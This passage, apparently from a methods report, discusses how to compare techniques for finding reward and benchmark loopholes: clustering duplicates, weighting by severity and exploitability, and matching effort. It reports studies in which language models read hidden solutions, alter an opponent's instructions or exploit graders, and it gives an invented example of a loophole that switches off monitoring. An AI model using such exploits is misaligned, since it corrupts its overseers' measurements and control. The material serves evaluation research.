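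To decide when to stop, they chose the number of clusters with the best silhouette score. For one failure, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its cluster and *b* its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The failure's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, which is high when the failure is close to its own cluster and far from the others. Igor uses the same score, and Jiang and colleagues point out that it is undefined for a single cluster, so the software will always find at least two clusters, even if every report describes the same bug.

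Sorokin and colleagues clustered the failures once and used those clusters for every search method, so the same standard of similarity applied to all of them. They then drew a random sample of failures from each method, equal in size to the shortest list, and repeated the draw 20 times. They measured coverage (the share of all clusters that appeared in a sample) and how evenly the failures were spread across clusters.

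Comparing the methods by how many clusters of failures they covered, rather than how many failures they found, changed which looked best. STELLAR, one of the methods, keeps searching near inputs that have already caused failures. In tests of whether GPT-4o would give unsafe answers, it found an average of 216 failures in two hours, while random search found 77. In samples of equal size, however, random search covered 76% of the clusters and STELLAR covered 58%. Averaged over the six models in these safety tests, random search covered 65% and STELLAR covered 50%. Two versions of STELLAR that also rewarded variety found fewer failures than the original but covered more clusters (60% and 58%).

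Sampling the same number of reports from each method largely removes the bias from false splits. The expected count, *n* + *q*(*m* − *n*), equals (1 − *q*)*n* + *qm*. If *m* is the same for both methods, so is *qm*, and the method whose sample contains more loopholes has the higher expected count for any shared *q* below 1. In the earlier example, equal samples would prevent free search from getting the higher count just because it had 22 surplus reports.

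Comparing equal-sized samples of reports measures how varied each method's reports are, not how many loopholes it found. Suppose free search's 30 reports describe 12 loopholes, with 19 reports of one and a single report of each of the other 11. The checklist's 12 reports describe 10 loopholes. A random sample of 12 reports from free search will always include the common loophole, and it will include each of the others with probability 12 ÷ 30. On average, the sample contains 1 + 11 × 0.4 = 5.4 loopholes, so the checklist appears to have found more, 10 compared with 5.4, although free search found 12 in total.

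Discarding the extra reports makes sense if someone has time to read only twelve, but less sense if both methods had the same two hours and free search found two more loopholes in that time. A trial with reliable merging should therefore count the full lists and use equal samples to show how many duplicates each method produces. If merging is unreliable, equal samples offer some protection, but only against errors that affect both methods equally.

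The clusters also need checking. Sorokin and colleagues grouped failures by the text of the input and response, so two unsafe answers on different topics would probably fall into different clusters even if the same weakness in the model caused both. Coverage of these clusters shows the range of failures a method found, which is useful to testers but isn't a count of root causes. In a loophole trial, scorers could take a few entries from each cluster and test whether one fix blocks them all, which would reveal false merges. Trying the same fix on entries from neighbouring clusters would reveal false splits.

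## Weighting loopholes by severity and exploitability

After duplicates are merged, one finding might let an agent gain a few points on a single task through a rounding error, while another might let it write its own score on every task. Both add one to a plain count, so scorers may want to weight each finding by its severity, exploitability and reach.

### Estimating severity, exploitability and reach

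The most direct measure of severity is how much true value the designers lose when a system uses the loophole. If *J* is the expected return under the true reward, then:

Severity = *J*(intended behaviour) − *J*(exploit)

In the example from Skalse and colleagues, cleaning all three rooms is worth 3 to the owner and cleaning only the attic is worth 1. Cleaning only the attic has a severity of 2 when compared with cleaning all three rooms, but it is a gain of 1 when compared with doing nothing. Scorers therefore need to choose the reference behaviour before they rate anything.

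Designers who can't measure true value for millions of runs can often measure it for a few, for instance by asking people to inspect twenty finished programs. If nobody can run the exploit yet, scorers have to rely on experts' ratings of the likely harm.

When a trial covers many tasks, scorers can calculate reach by running the exploit on each one. For a single reward function, they can use the share of runs in which a system could get to a situation where the exploit works. This is a better measure than the share of situations in which the loophole is open, which can be badly misleading. In the boat-racing example, the trained boat stayed in a lagoon that was a small part of the course.

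Exploitability is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on the system. Scorers can train a system on the reward and see whether it finds the loophole, or they can prompt an existing model and count how often it uses the exploit, which takes less compute. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) used the second method with twelve language models. The models played text games such as Wordle and Battleship and had access to a simulated file system with planted exploits. A model could read a hidden solution or use a bug in the game's rules in single-player games, and could read or alter its opponent's instructions in two-player games. Software recorded each use of an exploit.

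| Planted exploit | Average share of runs with the exploit | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a hidden solution | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Using a bug in the rules | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Altering the opponent's instructions | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

The averages hide large differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bugs least of all twelve models but altered its opponent's instructions most. A trial that estimated exploitability with Gemini would therefore rank these two exploits in the opposite order from one that used the average.

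Small changes in the environment also affect how often models use an exploit. In one experiment, Roth and colleagues hid the solution to Wordle at six levels of difficulty. The easiest was a file whose location the prompt stated, and the hardest was an encrypted file among many decoys. Models used the exploit less as it became harder to find. Two of them, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, used it every time at the easiest level and never at the other five. Models also used exploits more on harder tasks. They used exploits less when the prompt forbade it, but did not stop entirely.

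A short test can underestimate exploitability. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often needed several games to discover the hidden solution. After a model had used the solution once, it almost always used it again. A one-game trial would have missed many of these cases.

### Exploits that bring no reward

An agent can also trigger an exploit without gaining from it. Roth and colleagues compared win rates in games with and without an exploit. Reading the hidden solution reliably helped, but results for the bugs were mixed because some were hard to turn into a win and the models did not always seem to understand how. Some uses may not have been deliberate, since an agent may open a file out of curiosity or, if it plays poorly, break a rule by mistake.

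In a trial of enumeration methods, exploitability combines the probability that a system tries an exploit with the probability that the attempt raises its reward. Suppose models try one exploit in 50% of runs and gain from 10% of those attempts, while they try another in 20% of runs and gain from 90%. The first exploit raises reward in 5% of runs and the second in 18%. Training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, so the second is probably the greater danger.

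Comparing win rates only roughly measures the gain from an exploit, because a model may use the exploit mainly in games it is already losing, which would make the exploit look less useful than it is. Scorers can avoid this by running the same exploit from the same starting positions with the loophole open and then closed.

### Expected loss

If scorers can measure all three quantities, the natural weight is their product:

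Expected loss per task = exploitability × reach × severity

Here exploitability is the probability that the system successfully uses the loophole on a task where it is open, reach is the share of such tasks, and severity is the average loss per use. These invented examples measure severity in points of true value:

| Loophole | Exploitability | Reach | Severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
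| Leaked answers on a few tasks | 0.5 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.1 |
| A timer that the agent can change | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| A way to switch off monitoring | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The product is a good guide to the average loss a particular system will cause its developers, but it can mislead in several ways, most importantly about future systems. Today's model almost never finds the way to switch off monitoring. If a more capable successor used it half the time, its expected loss would rise from 0.1 to 50, far more than the other two could ever reach. Scorers who weight by today's exploitability would give almost no credit to the method that found it. They can also report a second figure with exploitability set to 1, which is the expected loss if a system reliably used the loophole.

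Even for the current system, the leaked answers and the monitoring loophole are equal only on average. Developers can absorb frequent small losses but may not recover from a rare disaster.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when the quantities vary together. Suppose a loophole is open on every task. On half the tasks, the system uses it 80% of the time and each use loses 1 point. On the other half, the system never uses it, but each use would lose 9 points. The average exploitability is 0.4 and the average severity is 5, which gives an expected loss of 2 points per task. The actual expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. Scorers should multiply within each kind of task before averaging.

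The expected losses of different loopholes don't add up. An agent that can get full marks in two ways needs only one of them, so the other may look harmless until someone repairs the first. Wang and colleagues saw this when they repaired the benchmarks that BenchJack had attacked. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when they ran it again. The share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. If one method had found the original exploits and another had found the replacements, weights based on what agents did before the repair would have given nearly all the credit to the first method. Scorers can close the most popular loopholes and then test exploitability again.

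### Many narrow flaws and one general flaw

The BenchJack results also show how much a flaw's reach, the number of tasks it affects, can matter. The 219 flaws came from ten benchmarks and covered all eight of the tool's classes. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to one or two classes of major flaw in each benchmark. Failures to separate the agent from the grader were less common than some other flaws, but they tended to be exploitable on every task at once. Flaws in the grader's logic were more common and usually needed a different exploit for each task.

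SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. If one method found 40 flaws that each affected a different task, and another found a single flaw that affected every task, the first method would have 40 times as many findings but would expose only 8% of the tasks. If all the flaws were equally severe and exploitable, the single flaw would matter 12.5 times as much as the other 40 combined.

Reach can be misleading when a trial combines benchmarks of different sizes. A flaw in one task affects 6% of FrontierSWE, which has 17 tasks, but only 0.02% of NetArena, which has 5,030. Scorers who add up these shares give a FrontierSWE task about 300 times the weight of a NetArena task. That makes sense if the benchmarks are equally important, but not if a developer plans to use all the tasks in one training run.

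BenchJack also labels each flaw as low, medium, high or critical, but these labels would be a poor basis for comparing methods. The agent that finds a flaw also rates it, and its instructions name the four levels without defining them. Wang and colleagues say the label shows how exploitable the flaw is, so it mixes severity with exploitability. They also rate excessive permissions by what those permissions make possible in combination with other flaws. This is sensible for repairs, but a scorer who also counted the combination as a separate finding would count the same harm twice.

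### Turning labels into numbers

Most trials will have severity labels instead of measured losses. Labels such as low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances, so they don't determine the weights. Scorers who assign them 1, 2 and 3 have decided that one high finding is worth three low ones. If they assign 1, 10 and 100 instead, one high finding is worth a hundred low ones.

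Engineers have argued about this for years because of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method in which a team lists the ways a process could fail and scores each one. The team usually rates severity, probability of occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiplies the three to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, argue that this multiplication is invalid because a severity of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2. They set out four objections from an earlier critique by Bowles:

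- **Gaps.** Only 120 of the 1,000 values can occur. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900, so differences between scores are hard to interpret.
- **Duplicates.** Very different failures can share a score. For example, 24 combinations of ratings give 60.
- **Sensitivity.** Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity rating by one point increases the score to 256 in one case and 216 in the other.
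- **Missing costs.** The formula doesn't specify how much extra severity is worth a given reduction in probability.

The underlying problem is that nobody has shown what the ratings measure. If they were real measurements, gaps and duplicates would be harmless. A rare serious failure and a common mild one, for example, can have the same expected loss and should then get the same score. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that the FMEA severity scale puts annoyance, loss of secondary functions, loss of primary functions and danger to safety on a single line from 1 to 10. A comparable scale for loopholes might run from untidy code to sabotaged monitoring, and it's hard to see why equal steps along it would represent equal differences in severity.

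The error can be very large. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) gives a typical example from security risk assessment, where two scenarios with the same score have risks that differ by a factor of almost a thousand. This happens easily when each step on a scale stands for a tenfold increase. Suppose a rating of *k* for severity or probability means 10^*k* in some unit. Ratings of 1 and 6 then describe a risk of 10^7, and ratings of 2 and 3 describe a risk of 10^5, but both pairs multiply to 6. Adding the ratings would give 7 and 5, the correct order, because multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents. One method for assessing hazards in cars adds ratings on scales of roughly this kind. But scorers can justify adding only if they have defined each step as the same multiple of the one before.

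The choice of formula doesn't always affect what people do. *Application of an updated severity-based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* compared the risk priority number with a newer scheme that sorts failures into priority categories, and found the same failures at the top under both. This is partly because both use the same ratings and favour high severity.

### How well raters agree

Careful arithmetic can't help much if the ratings are unreliable. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises an experiment by Shebl, Franklin and Barber in which two hospital teams separately analysed the use of the same two antibiotics. Each team listed about 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The risk priority numbers totalled 1,165 for one team and 4,518 for the other, or roughly 23 and 90 per failure. The teams did not agree on any of the five most important failures.

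Shebl and colleagues later compared the teams' ratings with 22 incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years. In the incidents that matched failures on the teams' lists, the staff had recorded no harm or minor harm, but the teams had mostly scored the severity of those failures at 5 to 7 out of 10. The researchers suggest that the teams imagined the worst outcome, while the staff had seen what happened.

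The same difference could distort a comparison of enumeration methods. An agent that attacks a grader produces a recording of what the exploit did, while a reviewer with a checklist produces a description, which may leave scorers to imagine the consequences. They could then rate the same loophole as more severe when it came from the checklist. To prevent this, the organisers can ask scorers to rate the typical loss and the worst plausible loss separately for every finding.

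Other studies also found wide disagreement. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a radiotherapy centre individually rated 34 possible failures. For half of them, the ratings of severity, occurrence or detectability varied by more than 5 points on a ten-point scale. Averaging the ratings reduces noise but also narrows the range of scores. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, the risk priority numbers from one group of raters ranged from 1 to 320, but the averages for each failure ranged from 2 to 207. Averaging could also remove most of the weight from a loophole that only one expert recognises as disastrous.

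Computer security has similar difficulties with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst chooses labels that describe how hard a software flaw is to attack and what damage an attack could do, and a formula turns these into a score from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a survey in which 196 CVSS users rated some common types of vulnerability inconsistently, even though the formula is the same for everyone. In a follow-up survey, 68% of 59 participants gave different severity ratings for the same vulnerabilities. Most evaluators knew about the system's problems but still found it useful.

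Clearer definitions help scorers agree. In the comparison of risk priority numbers with priority categories, physicists initially disagreed partly because they had interpreted the failures differently. Their ratings moved closer together after they met and rewrote each failure as a concrete scenario. Before rating a loophole, scorers could likewise agree on what the system does, on which tasks and with what result. They can also replace some ratings with data. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* shows how a radiotherapy clinic can estimate occurrence and detectability from its own quality-control records. Scorers could similarly use training logs to estimate how often a system uses a loophole.

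### When the weights cannot change the winner

Some comparisons come out the same whatever reasonable weights the scorers choose. Two rules identify them.

Suppose first that the weights can be any non-negative numbers and that a method's score is the sum of its findings' weights. Method A is then guaranteed to score at least as high as method B if and only if A's findings include all of B's. If they do, A's score minus B's is the total weight of the findings that only A has, which can't be negative. If B has a finding that A lacks, giving that finding a weight of 1 and all others 0 would give B a score of 1 and A a score of 0.

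This rule will rarely settle a trial, because each method usually finds something that the other misses, and putting an extreme weight on that finding can change which method wins. But such a weight may be absurd. If the missed finding is a rounding error, few people would let it outweigh everything else.

A more useful rule applies when the weight depends only on the severity level and never falls as severity rises. Method A's weighted total is then guaranteed to be at least as high as method B's if and only if, for each severity level, A has at least as many findings as B at or above that level.

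To prove this, number the levels from 1 (least severe) to *k*, with weights 0 ≤ *w*₁ ≤ *w*₂ ≤ … ≤ *w*ₖ. Let *d*₁ = *w*₁, and for each higher level let *d*ₛ = *w*ₛ − *w*ₛ₋₁, the extra weight gained by moving up to level *s*. None of these steps is negative. A finding at level 3 has the weight *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃, so each step *d*ₛ counts once for every finding at level *s* or higher. If *A*ₛ and *B*ₛ are the numbers of findings at or above level *s*, then:

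Score of A − score of B = *d*₁(*A*₁ − *B*₁) + *d*₂(*A*₂ − *B*₂) + … + *d*ₖ(*A*ₖ − *B*ₖ)

If A has at least as many findings as B at or above every severity level, no term in the difference between their weighted totals is negative, so A's total is at least as high as B's. If A has fewer at or above some level *s*, B's total is higher when findings below *s* get a weight of 0 and all others get a weight of 1. This holds even if the weights must rise strictly with severity, because adding a tiny amount at each level would still leave B ahead.

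A method can satisfy this rule without having more findings at every severity level. Suppose A has 3 high, 2 medium and 3 low findings, and B has 1 high, 4 medium and 3 low. B has more medium findings, but the running totals from high to low severity are 3, 5 and 8 for A and 1, 5 and 8 for B, so no weights that rise with severity can put B ahead.

### Two inspection techniques

An experiment in usability inspection shows how counts and severity can favour different methods. In *Usability Inspection by Metaphors of Human Thinking Compared to Heuristic Evaluation*, Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2004) had 87 computer science students look for problems in a university web portal. Of these, 43 used heuristic evaluation, which is based on ten general principles such as consistency and preventing errors. The other 44 used a technique that Hornbæk and Frøkjær had devised, based on five metaphors for human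 thinking, including one that compares forming a habit to water eroding a landscape.

Hornbæk and Frøkjær merged duplicates without knowing which technique had found each problem, which left 341 distinct problems. Heuristic evaluation had found 249 of these and the metaphors 181, so 89 were found by both, 160 only by heuristic evaluation and 92 only by the metaphors. Because each technique found problems the other missed, either could score higher if there were no limits on the weights.

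The manager who had led the portal's development then rated each problem, also without knowing its source. The manager called 49% of the problems from heuristic evaluation cosmetic, compared with 33% of those from the metaphors. On a scale from 1 (very critical) to 3 (cosmetic), the average was 2.42 for heuristic evaluation and 2.21 for the metaphors, a highly significant difference. Much of the longer list consisted of problems that only one student had reported, and these were mostly minor. However, the manager also considered more of the problems from heuristic evaluation to be new, an average of 3.8 per student compared with 2.0 for the metaphors.

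Frøkjær and Hornbæk (2008), in *Metaphors of Human Thinking for Usability Inspection and Design*, give the average number of problems per student at each severity level. Adding these up from the most severe gives the running totals for the second rule:

| Severity | Heuristic evaluation | Metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Very critical | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Serious or worse | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Cosmetic or worse | 11.2 | 9.4 |

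The metaphors lead at the top two levels but heuristic evaluation leads overall, so the winner depends on the weights:

| Weights for cosmetic, serious and very critical | Heuristic evaluation | Metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| 1, 3, 9 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 133.6 | 173.2 |

Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between students. One student found 2 problems and another found 28, and the difference between the techniques in the average number of problems wasn't statistically significant. The table shows that the choice of numbers can decide the result, but it isn't strong evidence that either technique is better.

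Two later experiments gave different patterns. When 20 students compared the metaphors with cognitive walkthrough, a technique that follows a user's actions step by step, they found 31% more problems using the metaphors (an average of 11.8, compared with 9.0). They rated the two sets of problems about equally serious, but 38% of the problems found with the metaphors seemed likely to persist for experienced users, compared with 13% of those from the walkthrough. A severity rating that didn't include how long a problem lasts would not have shown this difference.

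In the third experiment, 55 students tested a spoken telephone service and a mobile phone with three techniques, including one in which users think aloud. The students rated the problems found with the metaphors as the most serious of the three for the telephone service and the least serious for the mobile phone. Representatives of the companies also rated the problems, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between the techniques for either product. Weighting by the students' ratings would therefore make the metaphors look strong on the telephone service and weak on the mobile phone. With the companies' ratings, most of the difference between techniques would come from the number of problems each one found.

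### The case for plain counts

Results like these give some support to people who prefer not to weight findings at all. They argue that a count is crude but hard to manipulate, while a severity rating is noisy and lets the rater change the result. Participants have an interest in making their findings sound alarming. Developers have an interest in playing severity down because, as Hornbæk and Frøkjær acknowledge, severe problems mean more work for them. Someone who wants a particular method to win can raise a few borderline ratings without saying anything clearly false.

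Steep weights make this worse because a few findings then determine the total. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*², which is the number of equally weighted items that would carry as much information. For a list of ten minor findings and one severe one, weights of 1 and 3 give an effective sample size of about 8.9. Weights of 1 and 100 reduce it to about 1.2, so the comparison depends almost entirely on whether the scorers were right about the severe finding.

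But plain counts also weight findings, by treating them all as equally important, which is probably further from what developers want than even a rough severity scale. Counts can also be manipulated by submitting many trivial loopholes. Random rating errors that affect both methods equally make a result less certain but don't consistently favour one method, whereas a plain count always favours the method that finds more trivial loopholes. Noise is a stronger objection to fine scales and steep weights than to a simple division between severe and minor findings, provided that raters mostly agree on that division.

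### Reporting counts by severity band

A reasonable compromise is to sort findings into three or four severity bands and publish the count for each. Readers can then apply their own weights, or add up the counts if they distrust the ratings. Before the search starts, the organisers should define the bands by the consequences of the loopholes in them, with an example of each. A minor loophole might waste some training, a serious one might make a model unusable for its purpose, and a critical one might teach it to disable safeguards. At least two scorers should rate each finding independently, and the organisers should publish how often the scorers disagreed.

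Exploitability can go in a separate column from severity, with entries such as "a current model used it", "someone demonstrated it" and "argued only". This keeps a critical loophole visible even if no current model can use it, whereas a single combined score might make it look negligible. The organisers should name the models they tested, because a stronger attacker could change a finding's entry. If the trial covers many tasks, they can also report how many of them each finding affects.

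Bands have their own drawbacks. A small disagreement can move a finding near a boundary into another band, and the top band may include both a bad week of training and a catastrophe. Each band also contains few findings, so a lead of one or two may be due to chance.

When neither method finds more loopholes at or above every severity level, the organisers can calculate the weight at which the winner changes. Suppose the checklist finds 4 severe and 5 minor loopholes, and free search finds 2 severe and 10 minor. If a minor loophole counts as 1 and a severe one as *w*, the checklist wins when 4*w* + 5 > 2*w* + 10, which means *w* > 2.5. Many developers would agree that a severe loophole is worth at least three minor ones, and so would choose the checklist. If one of the checklist's four severe findings should have been rated minor, the threshold would rise to 4. Publishing both thresholds shows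 readers how much the result depends on their own values and how much on a single rating.

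## Matching effort, time and information

A method can find the most loopholes, weighted or not, because its users had more time, a better model or access to the grader's code. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss this problem for attack success rates, the share of attacks on an AI system that a judge counts as successful. They liken it to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Recruiting more patients wouldn't make the comparison valid, because the two figures measure different things. On their account, a success rate has a clear meaning only if researchers state the attackers' constraints, resources and information. Researchers need to give the same details about a method's users when they report how many loopholes it found.

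### What to match and what to report

Organisers should record at least these for each method:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Person-hours | Time that people spent searching, writing reports and supervising tools |
| Elapsed time | Hours from the start of the search to the last report |
| Set-up | Time spent writing the checklist or prompt and adapting it to this reward function |
| Training | Time spent teaching participants, and their earlier experience |
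| Participants | How many people or agents searched, and whether they worked together |
| Compute | Model, settings, number of runs, tokens and cost |
| Information | Access to the reward code, reference solutions, known exploits and scores |
| Stopping | Time allowed, time used, and who decided to stop |
| Checking | Time that scorers spent on the method's reports |

The organisers of a comparison can't match every resource at once. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Snyk, ran Claude models in five configurations to search ten small JavaScript projects for security flaws. The most expensive configuration took 1.4 times as long as the cheapest, used 1.9 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and cost 5.7 times as much. A trial that gave both the same time would therefore give the expensive one about four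 times the money. The organisers have to match the resource that the eventual users will run short of, and report how much of the others each method used.

A method may also use less time than it was allowed. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) shows that when AI agents end their own runs, curves of performance against time reflect both how long the agents persist and how much progress they make. If an agent has 16 hours and quits after two, its score doesn't show what its method would find in 16. Organisers can restart agents that quit early, provided they do so for every method.

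The time spent checking reports is easy to leave out when measuring effort, because scorers do the checking after the search. If each report takes ten minutes to check, 30 reports take five hours and 10 reports take less than two. A team that adopts the method will also have to do this checking.

### Charging for set-up

The argument for counting set-up as part of a structured method's effort is that somebody has to do it. An organisation that wants to review one reward function this week must find or write a checklist, learn to use it and adapt it, while someone searching without a set method can start at once. *Exploratory Testing* (2017), a study of four companies in Sweden, includes the effort of preparing and maintaining test cases among the factors that separate scripted from exploratory testing.

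One argument for spreading preparation time across trials is that people can reuse most of the work. Suppose that writing a checklist takes 40 hours, learning to use it takes 2, and adapting it to each reward function takes 1. The first review takes 43 hours of preparation before any searching. If the same person reviews 20 reward functions, the average preparation time per review is 40/20 + 2/20 + 1 = 3.1 hours.

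AI agents can spread their effort across tasks in a similar way. When Zhong and colleagues hardened 100 KernelBench tasks, the repairing agents shared their fixes. The final grader for the first task contained fixes from 13 other tasks and none from its own. If the organisers had counted only each task's own repairs, the first task would have appeared to need almost no effort.

To spread the hours spent on a checklist across its uses, organisers need to forecast how often people will use it before it goes out of date. The guide to known Terminal Bench exploits, for example, stopped helping attackers after one change to the grading. Organisers can avoid forecasting by publishing the hours for writing, training and adapting separately, so that readers can divide each by the number of uses they expect.

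Free search also draws on earlier work. Someone may have spent a week improving the prompt, or the participants may have ten years of experience. A trial does not match effort if it counts the checklist group's two hours of training but ignores the other group's expertise. Assigning people to methods at random at least makes the groups' average experience similar.

### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct findings against effort. It usually flattens, because people find the easy loopholes first and each new one then takes more effort to find.

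Suppose a structured method needs 2 hours of set-up and then finds 20(1 − *e*^(−0.1*t*)) loopholes in *t* hours of search, while free search needs no set-up and finds 12(1 − *e*^(−0.4*t*)). The structured method can find up to 20 loopholes and finds about 10% of its remaining ones each hour, compared with up to 12 loopholes and about 33% each hour for free search.

| Total hours, including set-up | Free search | Structured method |
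|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| 11 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 16 | 12.0 | 15.1 |

The curves cross just before 11 hours, so a half-day trial and a two-day trial would have different winners. Whether set-up time counts towards the trial matters most near the crossing. In a ten-hour trial, free search wins by 11.8 to 11.0 if set-up time counts, and loses by 12.6 to 11.8 if it doesn't.

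When returns diminish, finds per hour is a misleading way to compare methods that ran for different lengths of time. In this example, free search finds 3.3 loopholes per hour over 2 hours but 0.75 per hour over 16. If one team ran free search for 2 hours and another ran the structured method for 16, the rates would be 3.3 and 0.9. Free search would look more than three times as efficient, even though it finds fewer loopholes than the structured method when both run for 16 hours.

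The average rate is also a poor guide to which method to use next. After 4 hours, free search has averaged 2.4 loopholes per hour and the structured method 0.9. But a fifth hour of free search would add 0.8 loopholes, compared with 1.6 for the structured method. A team with a full day might do best to search freely for a few hours and then switch to the structured method, depending on how many of the same loopholes the two methods find.

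Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, compared four techniques for finding security vulnerabilities, using both totals and hourly rates. They tested a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. Two of the techniques were manual and resemble the methods in a loophole trial. Systematic testers wrote and followed test cases based on a published security standard, while exploratory testers made up tests as they went. The other two techniques used automatic tools. Tools that scan source code found the most vulnerabilities, but exploratory testing found more severe ones, and each technique found some that the others missed. The manual techniques found at least as many vulnerabilities per hour as the automatic ones. Earlier studies by Austin and colleagues, on systems less than an eighth of the size, had found that the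 automatic tools were faster.

The order in which methods are used can distort their hourly rates. *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (2021) describes a related course in which students found an average of 2.38 vulnerabilities per hour by exploratory testing, more than with systematic testing or tools. But exploratory testing was the last assignment, so the students may have been using what they had learned in the earlier ones. The teams also worked separately, and only 191 of the more than 450 vulnerabilities they recorded were distinct and real. Counting only those, the class found vulnerabilities at less than half the recorded rate.

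### Real curves that cross

Klees and colleagues compared two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, on nm, a program that lists the names in compiled files. Each fuzzer started from three sample files. After 6 hours, AFLFast had a median of 4 crashes and none of the AFL runs had found any. After 24 hours, AFL led with 14 to AFLFast's 8. Both differences were statistically significant. A six-hour trial and a one-day trial can therefore disagree even when they use the same measure. The counts don't show which fuzzer found more bugs, because they use AFL's rule for unique crashes.

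Which method does better can also change with the compute budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares ways of using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, taking the best of several independent attempts solved 80.0% of tasks, while an agent that kept revising one attempt after feedback solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, the revising agent was ahead, 93.3% to 77.8%. A search for exploits can use either strategy, though these results are for solving tasks, not finding loopholes.

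The right length for a trial may differ between reward functions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the gains from larger token budgets vary sharply between benchmarks. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent that wrote tasks for another model scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. Of the three task collections, the one with the lowest score at 45 minutes gained the most, and a different one had the highest score at each length.

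Klees and colleagues recommend running fuzzers for at least 24 hours and plotting the whole curve, since a long run also shows the result at any shorter time. They say the area under the curve gives more weight to early finds, but they don't consider it a substitute for the plot. In the invented example, the area over 16 hours is 162 loophole-hours for free search and 129 for the structured method, so free search scores higher even though it finds three fewer loopholes. Comparing methods by area would suit a team that may have to stop at any moment, but not one that is sure to have two days.

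### Repeated runs and stronger attackers

If each method is run only once, the weaker one can come out ahead by chance. When the fuzzers AFL and AFLFast were tested on the program nm, starting from an empty file, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashes and one AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs each, the median was 448 crashes for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast. Of the 32 fuzzing papers that Klees and colleagues surveyed, 17 did not mention the number of runs, which probably means there was only one.

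Their advice had a limited effect. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that researchers took "a sufficient number of trials" to mean anything from 3 to 20. Many of them ran no statistical tests, which make little sense with so few runs. Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce claims from eight papers but did not fully succeed.

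With AI agents, organisers also need to hold the model constant. Rajan attacked the same 49 programming tasks with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and a newer one, Claude Sonnet 5.5. These are the numbers of vulnerable tasks after the check against the reference fix:

| Attacker | Vulnerable tasks in each run | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 11 | 22.4% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 28, 29, 28 | 57.8% |
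| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 14, 18, 15 | 32.0% |

Changing the model while keeping the same prompt and tests added 17 or 18 tasks. If a trial ran a checklist on the newer model and free search on the older one, a difference of this size could come entirely from the model. Rajan concludes that a rate of vulnerable tasks reflects both the tests and the attacker. Organisers should ideally repeat a trial with two models of different strength, since a checklist might help a weak model and add nothing for a strong one.

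The three runs found 28, 29 and 28 vulnerable tasks, but together they found 35 different ones. Rajan reports that 29 tasks were vulnerable in at least two runs, so 21 were vulnerable in all three, 8 in two and 6 in only one. Comparing one method's single run with the pooled results of another method's three runs would credit the second method with about seven extra tasks just because it had more runs.

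Pooling runs adds far more findings when an agent's reports vary from run to run. Tal and colleagues ran each model configuration five times on each project. They used the results of Snyk's own scanner as the reference list, so the study measures agreement with one product. Of the 158 findings that matched the list, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. One round of runs produced an average of 71 of these other findings, so pooling five rounds more than doubled the number.

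Some of those extra findings were false alarms, although at least one was probably a real flaw that the scanner had missed. Pooling runs without checking the reports would therefore reward a method for making different mistakes each time. Organisers should give every method the same number of runs, and publish the average per run and the pooled total after checking.

### What searchers can see

Sonnet 5.5 found exploits on nearly twice the share of Rajan's tasks when it was shown part of the reference fix. Access to the grader's code can matter even more. When Rajan attacked 62 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.1, a newer version of the benchmark, only an attacker that had read the tests found any exploits, on two tasks.

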